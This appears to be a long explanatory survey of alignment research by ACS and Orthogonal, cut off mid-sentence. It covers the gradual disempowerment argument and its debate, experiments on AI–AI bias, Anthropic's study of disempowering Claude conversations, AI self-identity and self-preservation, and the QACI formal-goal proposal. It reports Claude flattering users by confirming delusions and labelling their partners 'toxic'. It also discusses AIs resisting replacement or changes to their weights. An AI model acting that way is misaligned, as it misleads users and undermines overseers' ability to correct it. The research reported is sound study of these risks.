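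*Position*, a 2025 ICML position paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that humanity faces an existential risk from gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human participation they depend on. Its co-authors include Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, and David Krueger, whose earlier work had influenced ACS.

Their argument begins with why large institutions serve people at all. People exert some explicit control by voting and choosing what to buy. But institutions also depend on people. Companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread through people. A government that starves its population soon has no economy or army, and a culture that persuades its members to stop working or having children tends to die out. This dependence keeps institutions at least roughly in line with human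 needs, even when nobody enforces this.

AI can remove the dependence without any AI disobeying its owner. Imagine a firm that pays $5,000 a month for each of its five employees and $1,000 for each of its five AI workers, or $30,000 in total. A competitor with ten equally good AI workers pays $10,000, so investors will prefer it. The first firm's managers may value their employees, but they can't keep them for long if customers go elsewhere. Human labour becomes worthless as firms each make the reasonable decision to replace their staff.

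The same thing can happen to the state and to culture. A government that gets its revenue from companies run by AI has less reason to care what its citizens think, and AI gives it more power to watch and influence them. AI systems can write the songs, arguments and jokes that people hear and read, so an ideology that harms its followers and makes them unproductive no longer dies out for that reason.

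Kulveit and colleagues stress that these losses reinforce each other. People with less money have less influence over politicians and over what the media produce. AI-made media may persuade them that insisting on human control is backward, and they may then vote for laws that hand over more of the economy. People might be able to reverse a decline in one area while they keep their power in the other two, but once all three have declined, they have lost the usual means of correction. The authors think this could become permanent and might end in extinction, because people need food, land and energy that a machine economy could use for something else. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it, and that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions is not enough.

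"Gradual Disempowerment" applies ACS's older ideas, which still lack a mathematical theory. It treats companies and states as agents made of people, and the danger is that they will keep going when the people in them no longer matter. The lack of mathematics makes the paper much easier to understand than a theory of hierarchical agency, but it also leaves no way to calculate how strong the feedback is or when it becomes irreversible.

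### Would anyone remain in charge?

Tom Davidson spent a couple of days on the paper and published his reactions as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He had not seen a version of the scenario that disempowered everyone, did not depend on misaligned AI, and was as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or a coup by people who control AI. He argued that if AI systems are well aligned, a few people will probably end up with nearly all the power. He guessed that all humans losing power despite aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

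He began with the economy. People may lose their wages, but some of them will still own the companies, chips and land. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to owners, who are human. If AIs earn wages, competition among cheap copies could push those wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving the AIs nothing to save. If they earned more, governments could tax the excess and give the money to people.

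Kulveit answered that property and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them, so this defence relies even more on the state, whose loyalty is in question. Davidson objected that property already depends entirely on the state. Another defender of the paper replied that a worker who loses all her savings can live on her next wage, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If everyone lives like the pensioner, a single failure of the state is much more dangerous. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) raises another problem, which is that laws can protect people who no longer have any leverage only if something enforces them. The enforcer would be either another AI, in which case the protection depends on that AI's concern for people, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

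The two sides also disagreed about culture. Davidson expected people with money to decide what AI produces, because they are the customers. He thought those who chose harmful content would do visibly badly and lose influence. Kulveit replied that economists usually take customers' preferences as given, whereas culture largely creates them. He said that anonymous Twitter accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with very little money, influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer. Davidson pointed out that people would own the AI systems that make culture. That weakens the comparison only slightly, since companies that profit from clickbait have human owners too.

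They disagreed most sharply over whether the heads of the American and Chinese governments and of the leading AI companies would lose power. Davidson couldn't see how they would if truthful AI advisers warned them in time, since these few dozen people would deal with each other repeatedly and have strong reasons to coordinate. Kulveit thought this misunderstood large organisations, which often control the person nominally in charge more than that person controls them. Officials still do many things in the name of the British king, for example, though he has little say in them. Kulveit thought government AI would probably serve the government as an institution, and the humans in office would end up approving its decisions. AI that served the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and he expected both the state and its citizens to resist that.

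A reader found the example of kings unconvincing. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II lost his throne to a rival, and later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully partly because they knew this history. This looks more like the violent takeover in older accounts of AI risk than like a slow loss of influence. The reader acknowledged that writers had also persuaded some aristocrats to share power, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

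One of Kulveit's co-authors gave another reason why leaders might fail to coordinate. Some would agree to give their AI full control of what they own after a hundred years, in exchange for being rich and powerful until then. Others would have to make similar bargains to keep up. Davidson replied that leaders could hand their affairs to an AI that shared their goals, so the scenario still seemed to require misalignment. The co-author disagreed, but then conceded that his main worry was a little different. He thought safe AI would perform much worse than unsafe AI, so competition would stop people from using safe AI, and the world would have misaligned AI even though somebody knew how to align it.

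That important concession suggests that Davidson was largely right about where the danger comes from, since competition does most of its harm by pushing people to use AI that doesn't serve them. But the paper still adds something to older accounts, because none of these AIs has to seek power or plan a rebellion. Davidson built a stronger version, in which about twenty companies compete to sell slightly misaligned AI and customers adopt whatever beliefs make them comfortable with it. He found this version more convincing than he had expected. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a similar outcome without any competitors, in which a single AI with a correctly specified goal of human welfare has reason to leave people in formal authority while making that authority ineffective.

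Whether a few dozen humans stay in charge also matters less to most people than people in the debate suggest, because almost everyone loses their influence either way. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* describes the case where AI remains a tool. The alignment problem then moves from the machines to the people who control them, and everyone else depends on how much those people care. The distinction matters more for deciding what to do, since laws against seizing power might prevent a coup but not a gradual loss of influence that nobody planned.

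Davidson also objected that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good thing, since people are often selfish and incompetent. This again depends on whom the AI is aligned with. He also saw little need to hurry, because a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond, with help from AI. Kulveit's co-author, however, thought the process was already under way in the competition between AI developers. Davidson's advice to wait is reasonable for problems that people can still fix once they notice them. It is less reassuring here, because gradual disempowerment would also weaken the voters, workers and press who would have to demand a response.

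### What other researchers made of it

The paper quickly attracted readers who worry about AI risk. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an early essay about it, contains the heading "We Finally Have a Good Paper". The essay's writer had tried for some time to make a similar case, with little success, and didn't know of any good solution either.

Researchers who classify AI risks then gave the scenario its own category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (August 2025) turned it into a flowchart in which AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. The flowchart captures the economic part but makes the argument look like a forecast of mass unemployment, which a generous welfare state could solve. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) includes the paper in a broader discussion of how people might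 lose control, and considers how humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

Others have worked on the causes of gradual disempowerment. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds short-sighted policymaking as another. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is more critical. It examines the mechanisms in the original paper and in a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and notes that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. If a war, a financial crisis or strict regulation halted that progress, institutions would need people for longer.

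By 2026, the paper had influenced how researchers describe AI risk, which is more than ACS's theory of hierarchical agency had achieved. These responses are mostly models, classifications and arguments, and they can't establish how likely the scenario is. Parts of the scenario can be measured, and researchers have already looked for signs of disempowerment in records of people's conversations with chatbots. The feedback between economy, culture and state is much harder to observe, because it would take years to develop and would involve whole societies.

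## ACS in Prague: experiments on language models

ACS started with theory in 2022, but ChatGPT came out later that year, and language models gave the group a way to test its ideas. By 2023, Gavenčiak and his colleague Ada Böhm had written Interlab, software that ACS later used to process models' answers. *AIs Favoring AIs*, an experiment by Laurito, Davis and colleagues including Gavenčiak, Böhm and Kulveit, appeared at an ICML workshop in 2024. Such experiments need little equipment, since anyone can query a commercial model for a small fee. They also gave outsiders something to check, which the theory of hierarchical agency had not yet done.

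### Do language models prefer each other's prose?

Economists test for discrimination by sending employers job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. A well-known Swedish study used Swedish-sounding names on some applications and Arab-sounding names on others. In *AI–AI bias*, published in *PNAS*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to test whether language models discriminate against humans. They didn't tell the models who had written each text, so the only clue was the prose style. Three of the paper's six authors, Gavenčiak, Böhm and Kulveit, belonged to ACS.

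The team collected 109 products from a shopping site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each product had a seller's description, each paper an abstract and each film a Wikipedia plot summary, all written by people. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5) then wrote competing texts. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's description to a list of features, and the models saw only the title and that list. For the papers, they received everything except the abstract, along with a length limit, because their abstracts were otherwise two or three times as long as the human ones. For the films, they received only the title and year.

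Each of the same five models then saw the human text and a machine text side by side, and recommended one product to a client, one paper for a literature review or one film to buy. It saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Because the models were always choosing between items rather than judging the writing, a model that kept picking the machine-written version was treating the style of the description as evidence about the item.

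Models may prefer machine-written texts because they are better, in which case people should prefer them too. So Laurito and colleagues asked 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, to make the same choices without knowing who had written the texts. The researchers count a preference as bias only if models chose the machine-written text more often than people did.

| Item | GPT-4's text, chosen by people | GPT-4's text, chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by people | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by models |
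|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

People mostly preferred the sellers' product descriptions, while models overwhelmingly preferred GPT-4's. The evidence from papers and films is much weaker, because people liked GPT-4's texts there too, and the gap disappears for films described by GPT-3.5. The film comparison is also less careful. A model that writes from a title and a year has to rely on what it remembers, so its summary may differ from Wikipedia's in facts as well as style.

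In *AI-AI Bias*, an earlier version without the films, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) were more cautious, calling the evidence of discrimination clear for products but inconclusive for papers. The human figures included people who had no preference. Of 279 human judgments on GPT-4's abstracts, 167 favoured the machine, 88 favoured the human author and 24 favoured neither. The team reported this as 60 per cent for the machine, but it would be 65 per cent without the undecided answers. The models' figures left out answers that made no clear choice, so the comparison slightly exaggerated the gap between humans and models for papers. This difference in counting would make little difference to a gap as large as the one for products.

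Another problem can make the preference look weaker than it is. Some models tend to pick whichever text comes first, and GPT-4 did so 73 per cent of the time with films. Suppose a model automatically picks the first text in 80 per cent of cases and prefers the machine's text in 90 per cent of the rest. Since the machine's text comes first half the time, the model picks it in 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58 per cent of cases, which looks like a mild preference. Showing each pair in both orders stops this tendency from favouring either writer, but the tendency still hides some of the preference.

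Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, measured how often models choose by position. In the runs that recorded the order, a typical model decided about 40 per cent of items this way. Żatuchin, who works partly for the company Rankfor.AI, also tested whether each model favours its own writing. He rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid choices, allowing for the fact that some models write more appealing texts and some choose machine-written text more often in general. Models chose their own texts only 1.9 percentage points more often than these factors predicted, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. In 4 of 15 comparisons, the model that favoured a text most was the one that had written it, compared with 3 expected by chance.

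The data would very probably have revealed a self-preference of five points, but might not have revealed one of two or three. According to the workshop paper's subtitle, language models favour "their own generated content". That is true of language models as a group, but these data give no sign that GPT-4, for instance, recognises and favours its own text. For anyone worried about people losing influence, a preference shared across models is worse than self-preference, because switching to a competitor's assistant wouldn't help a human seller.

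Laurito and colleagues describe two ways this could matter. If people use models as assistants, sellers and job applicants may have to pay for a model to write for them, which the team calls a "gate tax". In a more speculative future, AI agents that run businesses might deal mostly with one another and gradually leave people out. Going by the product figures, a seller who wrote her own advertisement would win only about 11 of every 100 sales against an otherwise identical rival who used GPT-4. The effect in an actual market would probably be smaller, because real buyers also compare prices and reviews, and the experiment removed every difference except the prose.

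The team also acknowledges that its human test was small and preliminary, and that research assistants are not real customers. It used only one prompt for each type of choice. It also could not tell whether the models favored machine prose itself or disfavored signs of an author's class, race or nationality, which machine prose tends to lack. If the second explanation is right, the models would be repeating a familiar form of discrimination, and the people it hurt most might be those least able to pay for a good model. All five models are also old by the standards of 2026, and developers may since have strengthened or reduced the tendency.

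### Signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

The study of AI–AI bias put models in invented situations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

ACS played a modest role in the project and produced none of its data. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic led the project, designed and carried out all the experimental analysis, and wrote most of the paper. Miles McCain, also at Anthropic, helped with the technical side. Raymond Douglas, who belongs to both ACS and the University of Toronto, supervised the project with David Duvenaud of Toronto, and both helped with the writing and framing. They had written the gradual disempowerment paper with Kulveit, so part of the idea came from ACS.

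The team calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort her picture of reality by convincing her that the forest is worthless scrubland. It might distort her value judgment by pressuring her to put economic needs above the wildlife she cares about. Even if she understands the situation and knows what she values, it might distort her action by drafting a public comment that she submits although it doesn't express her view.

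A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each distortion. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with almost no such potential, for example purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The last column of the table below counts conversations with moderate or severe potential in which the user also seemed to have adopted a false belief or done something they regretted. The severe rates are from Anthropic's summary of the study.

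| Distortion | What counts as severe | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Each severe form occurs in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Together they could affect up to one in 700, if no conversation had more than one. Sharma and colleagues point out that, at the rate they found for severe reality distortion potential, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. The risk varied greatly by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some distortion,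 compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

In these conversations, Claude was more likely to agree too readily with users than to invent falsehoods, which it seldom did. Some users described ordinary technical glitches as proof that someone was watching them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Users also repeatedly asked Claude to judge who was right in a quarrel, and it labelled their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". When advising users on how to act, Claude most often wrote a complete script. Some users sent its messages to partners or relatives word for word, and a few came back to say they regretted it.

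An interaction can have potential for disempowerment without causing harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a visit to the doctor, who controls your treatment and much of what you know about your illness. The doctor could therefore mislead you, but most patients benefit from going. Similarly, a shy person who asks Claude to write a difficult letter may get one that says exactly what he means. The rating depends on how much he handed over to Claude, which a transcript shows, and much less on whether the letter served him well, which a transcript usually doesn't show.

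The direct signs of harm are incomplete too. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they would miss a person who regretted a message but never mentioned it to Claude, and they think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low. But classifier errors could make the figures too high. When the team compared Opus's ratings with those of people, over 95 per cent were within one level, so Opus could still have confused moderate with severe. Severe cases are so rare that if Opus wrongly gave a severe rating for reality distortion to one harmless conversation in 2,000, such mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the reported total.

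Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so to look for a trend, the researchers used a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Conversations about personal subjects became more common, but this can't fully explain the rise, since the rate also rose within those subjects.

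The new models may have contributed, but the increase took several months, while a release happens in a day. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems. Or people may have reported fewer simple errors as Claude made fewer of them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback. So the trend is real for the conversations people chose to rate, but it may not hold for Claude's users in general.

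Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's scripts or moral verdicts, but it stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Developers who train on such ratings could therefore reward behaviour that misleads people.

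The team tested this with a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will like. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each up to 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best answer. This didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much. So one standard training method doesn't seem to make the problem worse, but it can't be relied on to solve it. The team also published its prompts so that other companies could run the same analysis, which helps because Anthropic was studying its own product with its own models as judges.

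### What a model takes itself to be

The third project is closer to ACS's original interests. *The Artificial Self* (2026) starts from the question of what an AI refers to when it says "I". It could mean the current conversation, the persona it presents, the weights that produce its answers, or the whole family of models that share a name. People rarely have to ask this about themselves because each person has one body and one continuous stream of memories. For an AI, several answers are consistent, since anyone with the weights can copy a model, pause it or run it in thousands of conversations at once.

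The answer matters because, according to many arguments about AI risk, an AI with goals will try to preserve itself. An AI that identifies with its weights might resist having them changed or deleted. One that identifies with its persona might not care about the weights but might try to get its conversations into the next model's training data. One that identifies with its model family might see being replaced by a newer version as something like growing older. If many copies think of themselves as one collective, they might sacrifice individual copies, as a hive sacrifices individual bees.

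An AI's situation also affects which actions make sense. A person who suspects that someone is trying to trick them can say so and refuse to continue. But if a chatbot does this, the user can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and use what the refusal revealed to try a different approach, and the chatbot won't remember the first attempt. The ACS team concludes that an AI in this position should follow fixed policies and reveal little in each exchange, even if its goals are the same as a person's.

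The researchers used a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, to give models different identities. They found that changing the identity could alter a model's behaviour as much as changing its goal. In another experiment, models described their own nature differently depending on what the person they were talking to seemed to assume about it, even when the conversation was about something else.

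These results support the claim that identity affects behaviour, but they don't show that a model has an underlying self. Language models follow all kinds of descriptions, and a model told that it is its weights may behave like such an AI in a story. The ACS team largely accepts this, and argues that people's expectations shape how models behave, so asking an AI what it is partly determines the answer. The distinction may not matter much for safety, since an AI that acts out self-preservation could do the same damage as one that really wanted to survive.

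The team also tested which identities models prefer. Each model was given one identity and then rated, on a five-point scale, how much it would like to switch to each of seven. Models rated one of the seven, a version of the weights identity with contradictory statements added, far below the rest. The researchers think this is because a model trained to predict text builds up a picture of whatever is producing the text, and a consistent identity makes that easier. They expect AI systems that can reflect on themselves to move towards identities that make sense.

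A follow-up experiment tested this under harder conditions. The original experiment had only one incoherent identity and showed it next to the coherent version, which made the contradictions easy to spot. The follow-up used six identities, each with a coherent and an incoherent version, and never showed the two versions together. GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced 29,400 ratings in 4,200 trials.

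Every coherent identity still got a higher average rating than its incoherent version, so the original finding didn't depend on showing the two side by side. But contradictions lowered ratings much less when models were rating the identity they had been given. In 36 of the 48 combinations of an incoherent starting identity with alternatives, models rated the starting identity highest on average, and in the other 12 they rated it second.

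The result came mainly from GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, which always gave their own incoherent identity the highest average rating. GPT-4o rarely mentioned the contradictions, while Grok criticised other identities for contradicting themselves and called its own consistent. Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions but sometimes explained them away. In one answer it decided that somebody had planted the contradictory sentences as a test and that it could ignore them. In another it called the contradictions "productive".

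This weakens the expectation that confused identities will disappear on their own. Models prefer coherent identities when they compare them from outside, but whoever writes the system prompt has a large advantage, and a more capable model may be better at defending a confused identity. The result also strengthens the ACS team's claim that AI identities are easy to shape, because a model can keep even a contradictory identity it is given.

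The follow-up reports no error bars. Its new incoherent identities were written with a language model's help and may be less contradictory than the original one, which was still the least popular. A high rating for the current identity may also not reflect a preference. Grok often justified its top score by noting that the text matched its system prompt, so it may only have been recognising the passage. The follow-up also collected only ratings, so it doesn't show whether an AI with an incoherent identity behaves less predictably, which is the main reason to care about incoherence.

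### What the experiments owe to the theory

The AI–AI bias study took its method from labour economics, and the method does not depend on a theory of agents made of agents. Other researchers had already tested whether models recognise and favour their own text, so someone would probably have discovered without ACS that models favour machine-written text. That person might not have compared this preference with human choices or asked what happens when AI systems become each other's customers. The latter question comes from ACS's interest in ecosystems of AI systems, and it fits the gradual disempowerment argument.

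Anthropic would probably have studied conversations with Claude even without ACS. It had already built the tool for analysing them privately, and its researchers had published work on flattery by chatbots and on people who use Claude for companionship. Without the idea of disempowerment, they might have measured flattery and well-being and paid less attention to whose values a person was acting on. But *Who's in Charge?* doesn't test the argument about institutions. Sharma and colleagues say that people could lose control of the economy and culture whether or not chatbots distort their judgment. They suggest the two could be linked if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone while expressing values that nobody on the team holds, but a million separate conversations can't show whether that is happening.

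*The Artificial Self* is the paper that draws most on the theory. ACS was used to asking where one agent ends and a larger one begins, so when a model resisted replacement, it asked what the model was trying to preserve. Other researchers could easily have assumed that the model was protecting its weights, and tested ways to stop it. Even here, the theory suggested the question but did not predict the answer. A finished account of hierarchical agency should predict when a thousand copies of a model will act as one agent and when they will compete, and an experiment could then prove it wrong.

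## Orthogonal: a goal written as mathematics

When Leake launched Orthogonal in 2023, she thought most alignment researchers were studying the wrong kind of AI. She expected the future to be decided by an AI that, unlike language models, chooses whatever action best serves one fixed goal. She thought such an AI might emerge by accident from current methods, with a goal nobody had chosen. So she wanted to have a good goal ready, along with an AI designed from the start to pursue it.

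*Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023) sets out her plan. Orthogonal would first write a formal goal that leads to good worlds when an AI pursues it, and then design an AI that takes a formal goal as input and acts on it. A formal goal is an objective written entirely in mathematics, which an AI would pursue as written. An instruction like "help people" isn't one, because the AI has to decide what "help" means and may decide differently once it has learned more, whereas a formula has the same value no matter who works it out.

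### Working back from success

Leake calls her method backchaining. You start with an at least remotely plausible story in which the world survives superintelligence, and then ask what would have to happen first. In her story, an AI improves itself far beyond anyone's ability to correct it and still does good, so its goal has to stay good at any level of ability. A goal that rests on the AI's own concepts might not, because those concepts can change as the AI improves itself. The goal should therefore be a formula. But the formula still has to refer to something people care about, and finding a way to do that became Orthogonal's main research problem.

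Leake wants a goal that is aligned for any AI above a certain level of ability, because she fears that other methods work only up to a certain level. She tests a goal by imagining that its formula is given to a mathematical oracle with unlimited computing power. If the oracle would do good things, the goal is sound, and the remaining task is to build a limited AI that guesses well enough. An AI below the required level would still be dangerous, because it might destroy something valuable before it could see what the formula implies. Leake listed this among the problems she still had to solve.

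Backchaining keeps researchers away from questions that no plan depends on. Leake's examples are "what is the shape of human values?" and "what does GPT4 want?" The drawback is that a formal goal is useful only if somebody builds an AI that can accept one, whereas Simplex's work on belief states could be useful in many different futures. Leake thought the plan might save fewer than one in ten possible futures, but that these would be most of the futures anyone could save.

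Leake also argued, in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, that the lack of a powerful goal-pursuing AI shouldn't reassure anyone. Characters borrowed from a Japanese animated series present the argument. If publishing the design for such an AI gets everyone killed soon afterwards, then anyone still alive will notice that nobody has published one, whether the design is easy or hard. This weakens one reason for thinking the design is hard, but it gives no reason for thinking it is easy.

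Orthogonal published its work on the goal but said little about how to make an AI pursue it. Leake asked people with ideas about this to contact the group privately, and marked several research directions as possibly too dangerous to publish. This fits her fears, because an AI that can be given any formal goal can also be given a terrible one. It also means outsiders can judge only the group's work on the goal.

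### A question that nobody asked

Orthogonal's candidate for the goal is QACI, or question-answer counterfactual interval. Before anyone launches the AI, a computer generates a very large random file, which Leake calls the question blob. A blob is a particular string of data that the mathematics must locate inside a model of the world. In the first version of the proposal, a person opened this file, thought about it for a day and saved a second file, the answer blob.

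The question the person actually receives is noise, so their actual answer hardly matters. The formula instead uses the answer they would have given if the file had contained something else, such as "What should the utility function be?" followed by enough spaces to fill the file. Nobody ever asks this question, but there is presumably a fact about what the person would have written, just as there is about what you would have ordered yesterday in a restaurant you didn't visit. The AI has to estimate the person's answer, perhaps by studying them or running a detailed simulation.

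QACI places the whole interval before the AI's launch. The AI can't change the past, so it can't trick or pressure the person into choosing an easy goal. Letting the AI ask the person directly would be simpler but would allow this manipulation. The AI also doesn't choose the opening question, which is part of the formula. Leake took the idea of relying on a past user from PreDCA, a proposal by CORAL's Vanessa Kosoy in which the AI infers its user's goals.

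Leake's mathematical version no longer needs the real answer file. The person looks at the question as soon as the computer generates it. If it looks random, there is nothing to answer. If it contains a real question, the person spends the interval answering it and saves the reply. In reality the question file is always random, so only the person in the counterfactual world has to write an answer.

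### Why data is an easier target than diamonds

One reader suggested that Orthogonal first try its approach on a goal that might be easier, such as making as many diamonds as possible. A researcher from the group replied that diamonds are harder than alignment. To write that goal, you would have to define a diamond in terms of the universe's true physics, which nobody knows, and decide whether flawed crystals or simulated diamonds count. Human values are even harder to write down, and Leake accepts the old argument that they are too complex for anyone to list.

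A string of bits has an exact definition, so we can check whether a program has found the question blob by comparing its output with the file. Nobody has a right answer to compare with the output of a program meant to pick out all the diamonds in a model of the universe. A long random string is also very unlikely to appear anywhere else by chance. Two random bits match a given pair a quarter of the time, while 100 random bits match a given string less than once in 10³⁰ tries. An early account of the plan used a gigabyte of random data, which is eight billion bits.

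The formula therefore doesn't need to specify human values. It refers to a file, and the person who reads that file supplies the values. Orthogonal acknowledged that this gives that person all the power. The AI would fill the universe with diamonds if that person wanted it to.

The problem of physics remains, because a bit in a real computer is a pattern of electric charge, and some program has to translate charges into bits. Nobody has to write that program, though, because the formula covers every possible program and gives more weight to simpler ones. This helps only if the simplest programs that find the file do so by reading the actual computer, and much of the mathematics is meant to ensure that they do.

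### The formal pieces

The full construction appeared in 2023 in a post by Leake and Persson, *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. Leake gives its overall shape as

Score(action) = Σ Prior(*h*) · LooksLikeThisWorld(*h*) · HowGood(action, *h*),

where the sum runs over every hypothesis *h* about what the universe is like and where in it the AI is. This resembles the formula for expected utility, except that the hypotheses cover whole universes. The last two factors both depend on locating blobs. These are the main symbols:

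| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Ω | All possible world-states, each a complete snapshot of a universe |
| α | The starting state of one universe, which also determines its laws |
| Ωα | The prior over starting states |
| Ω→α(ω) | The weights of the states that can follow state ω in that universe |
| K⁻ | The simplicity prior |
| Loc | The function that locates a blob and weighs the ways of replacing it |
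| γ | One way of replacing a blob: given a new blob, it returns the changed world |
| *q*, *q*′ | The real question blob and its counterfactual replacement |
| μ₁, μ₂ | Two large files, the "observations", that help identify our world |
| ξ | Information that several searches can share |

Leake and Persson avoid choosing a theory of physics by using a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any quantum program, and treating each starting tape as a possible universe. One of these tapes should contain our physics. A moment reached after *n* steps has a weight proportional to 1/(*n* + 1)². After 100 steps, this is about one ten-thousandth of the starting weight. If the weight halved at every step, it would be less than one part in 10³⁰ by then, and a universe as old as ours would count for practically nothing.

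A simplicity prior is a probability distribution that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. For K⁻, Leake and Persson suggest that a program *l* bits long that produces an object after *n* steps should add

1 / (2ˡ · (*n* + 1))²

to the object's weight, before they rescale all the weights to sum to one. Each extra bit in the program divides its contribution by four, and slow programs also count for less.

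Loc looks for a blob *b* with two programs. One of them, *f*, takes a world-state ω apart into the blob and everything else, which Leake and Persson call τ (tau):

*f*(ω) = (*b*, τ).

The other program, *g*, puts the world back together with a different blob of the same length, so that *g*(*b*′, τ) is the counterfactual world. The two have to agree for every possible replacement. Whatever string *g* inserts, *f* must find that string again and leave the rest unchanged. Each pair that passes this test provides a replacement function γ, whose weight is

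Loc(α, δ, *b*, ξ)(γ) = Σ K⁻(*f*, *g*; ξ) · δ(ω) · 2⁻ⁿ · SimilarPasts(ω, *g*(*b*′, τ)) / (R(*g*) + R(*f*)).

K⁻ gives more weight to simple pairs of programs, and counts only once any information that both *f* and *g* use. The distribution δ specifies the period to search, such as the future of some earlier state. For each pair of programs, Loc keeps only the states with the highest value of δ, which should be the first ones in which the blob appears. The factor 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is now the length of the blob, averages over all possible replacements. R is the number of steps each program runs for. The formula does not penalise the size of τ, which has to hold the rest of the universe.

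SimilarPasts measures how much history the changed world shares with the original. It is large if many earlier states could have led to both worlds. Without this term, *g* could insert a new question by constructing a world in which somebody else was sitting at the computer, and the question would go to the wrong person.

### A world of eight bits

An imaginary world consists of the string 10001011. Bits 1 and 2 are the question, 10, and bits 3 and 4 are blank space for an answer. The "person" in this world reads bits 1 and 2 and, one step later, writes the opposite of each in bits 3 and 4. The world then becomes 10011011, with 01 as the answer.

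The pair 10 also appears by chance in bits 5 and 6, so a program can find the question in either place. Suppose it takes 3 bits to describe the programs that use bits 1 and 2, and 5 bits to describe those that use bits 5 and 6. With a factor of four per bit, their weights are 1/64 and 1/1,024, a ratio of 16 to 1. Assume that the two locations do equally well in every other respect. The formula now replaces the question with 01 and lets the world run for one step:

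| Location | Weight | Share | World with 01 inserted | One step later | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits 1 and 2 | 1/64 | 0.94 | 01001011 | 01101011 | 10 |
| Bits 5 and 6 | 1/1,024 | 0.06 | 10000111 | 10010111 | 01 |

In the first row, the person reads the new question and answers 10. In the second, the formula changes bits that the person never looks at, so the person still reads 10 and writes 01. The answer 10 ends up with 94 per cent of the weight and 01 with 6 per cent. If the false location had taken only 2 bits to describe, its weight would have been 1/16, and the wrong answer would have won with 80 per cent of the weight.

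A program can also produce a false copy by reading any two bits and correcting them. Bits 7 and 8, for instance, are 11, and flipping the second gives 10. The matching *g* can reverse the correction, so this pair passes the test for every replacement. But the program has to store the correction, which takes as many bits as the blob. For a two-bit question, two extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of 16. For a gigabyte of random data, the factor would be 4 to the power of eight billion. The blob's length therefore protects the formula from copies made this way as well as accidental ones.

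### Recognising the answer

The formula knows the question blob in advance, but it has to find an answer it has never seen. If it simply looked for strings that were easy to find, it might settle on a long row of zeros. Leake and Persson therefore require a signature on each answer:

Sign(π, *k*) = ExpensiveHash(π∥*k*)∥π.

Here π is the text of the answer, *k* is the counterfactual question, and ∥ joins two strings. A hash function turns any text into a random-looking string of fixed length. The signature is 2³¹ bits long, or about 270 megabytes, and the signed answer must be exactly as long as the question. A one-gigabyte question would leave about 730 megabytes for the answer's text.

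The people in the interval must be able to afford the hash, while the AI must not be able to compute it at all. It must also take longer than *f* and *g* can afford to run, or a program could manufacture a signed answer instead of finding one. Leake and Persson suggest a hash that needs a quantum computer, with the AI restricted to ordinary ones. They had not designed such a function. With it, the central definition is short:

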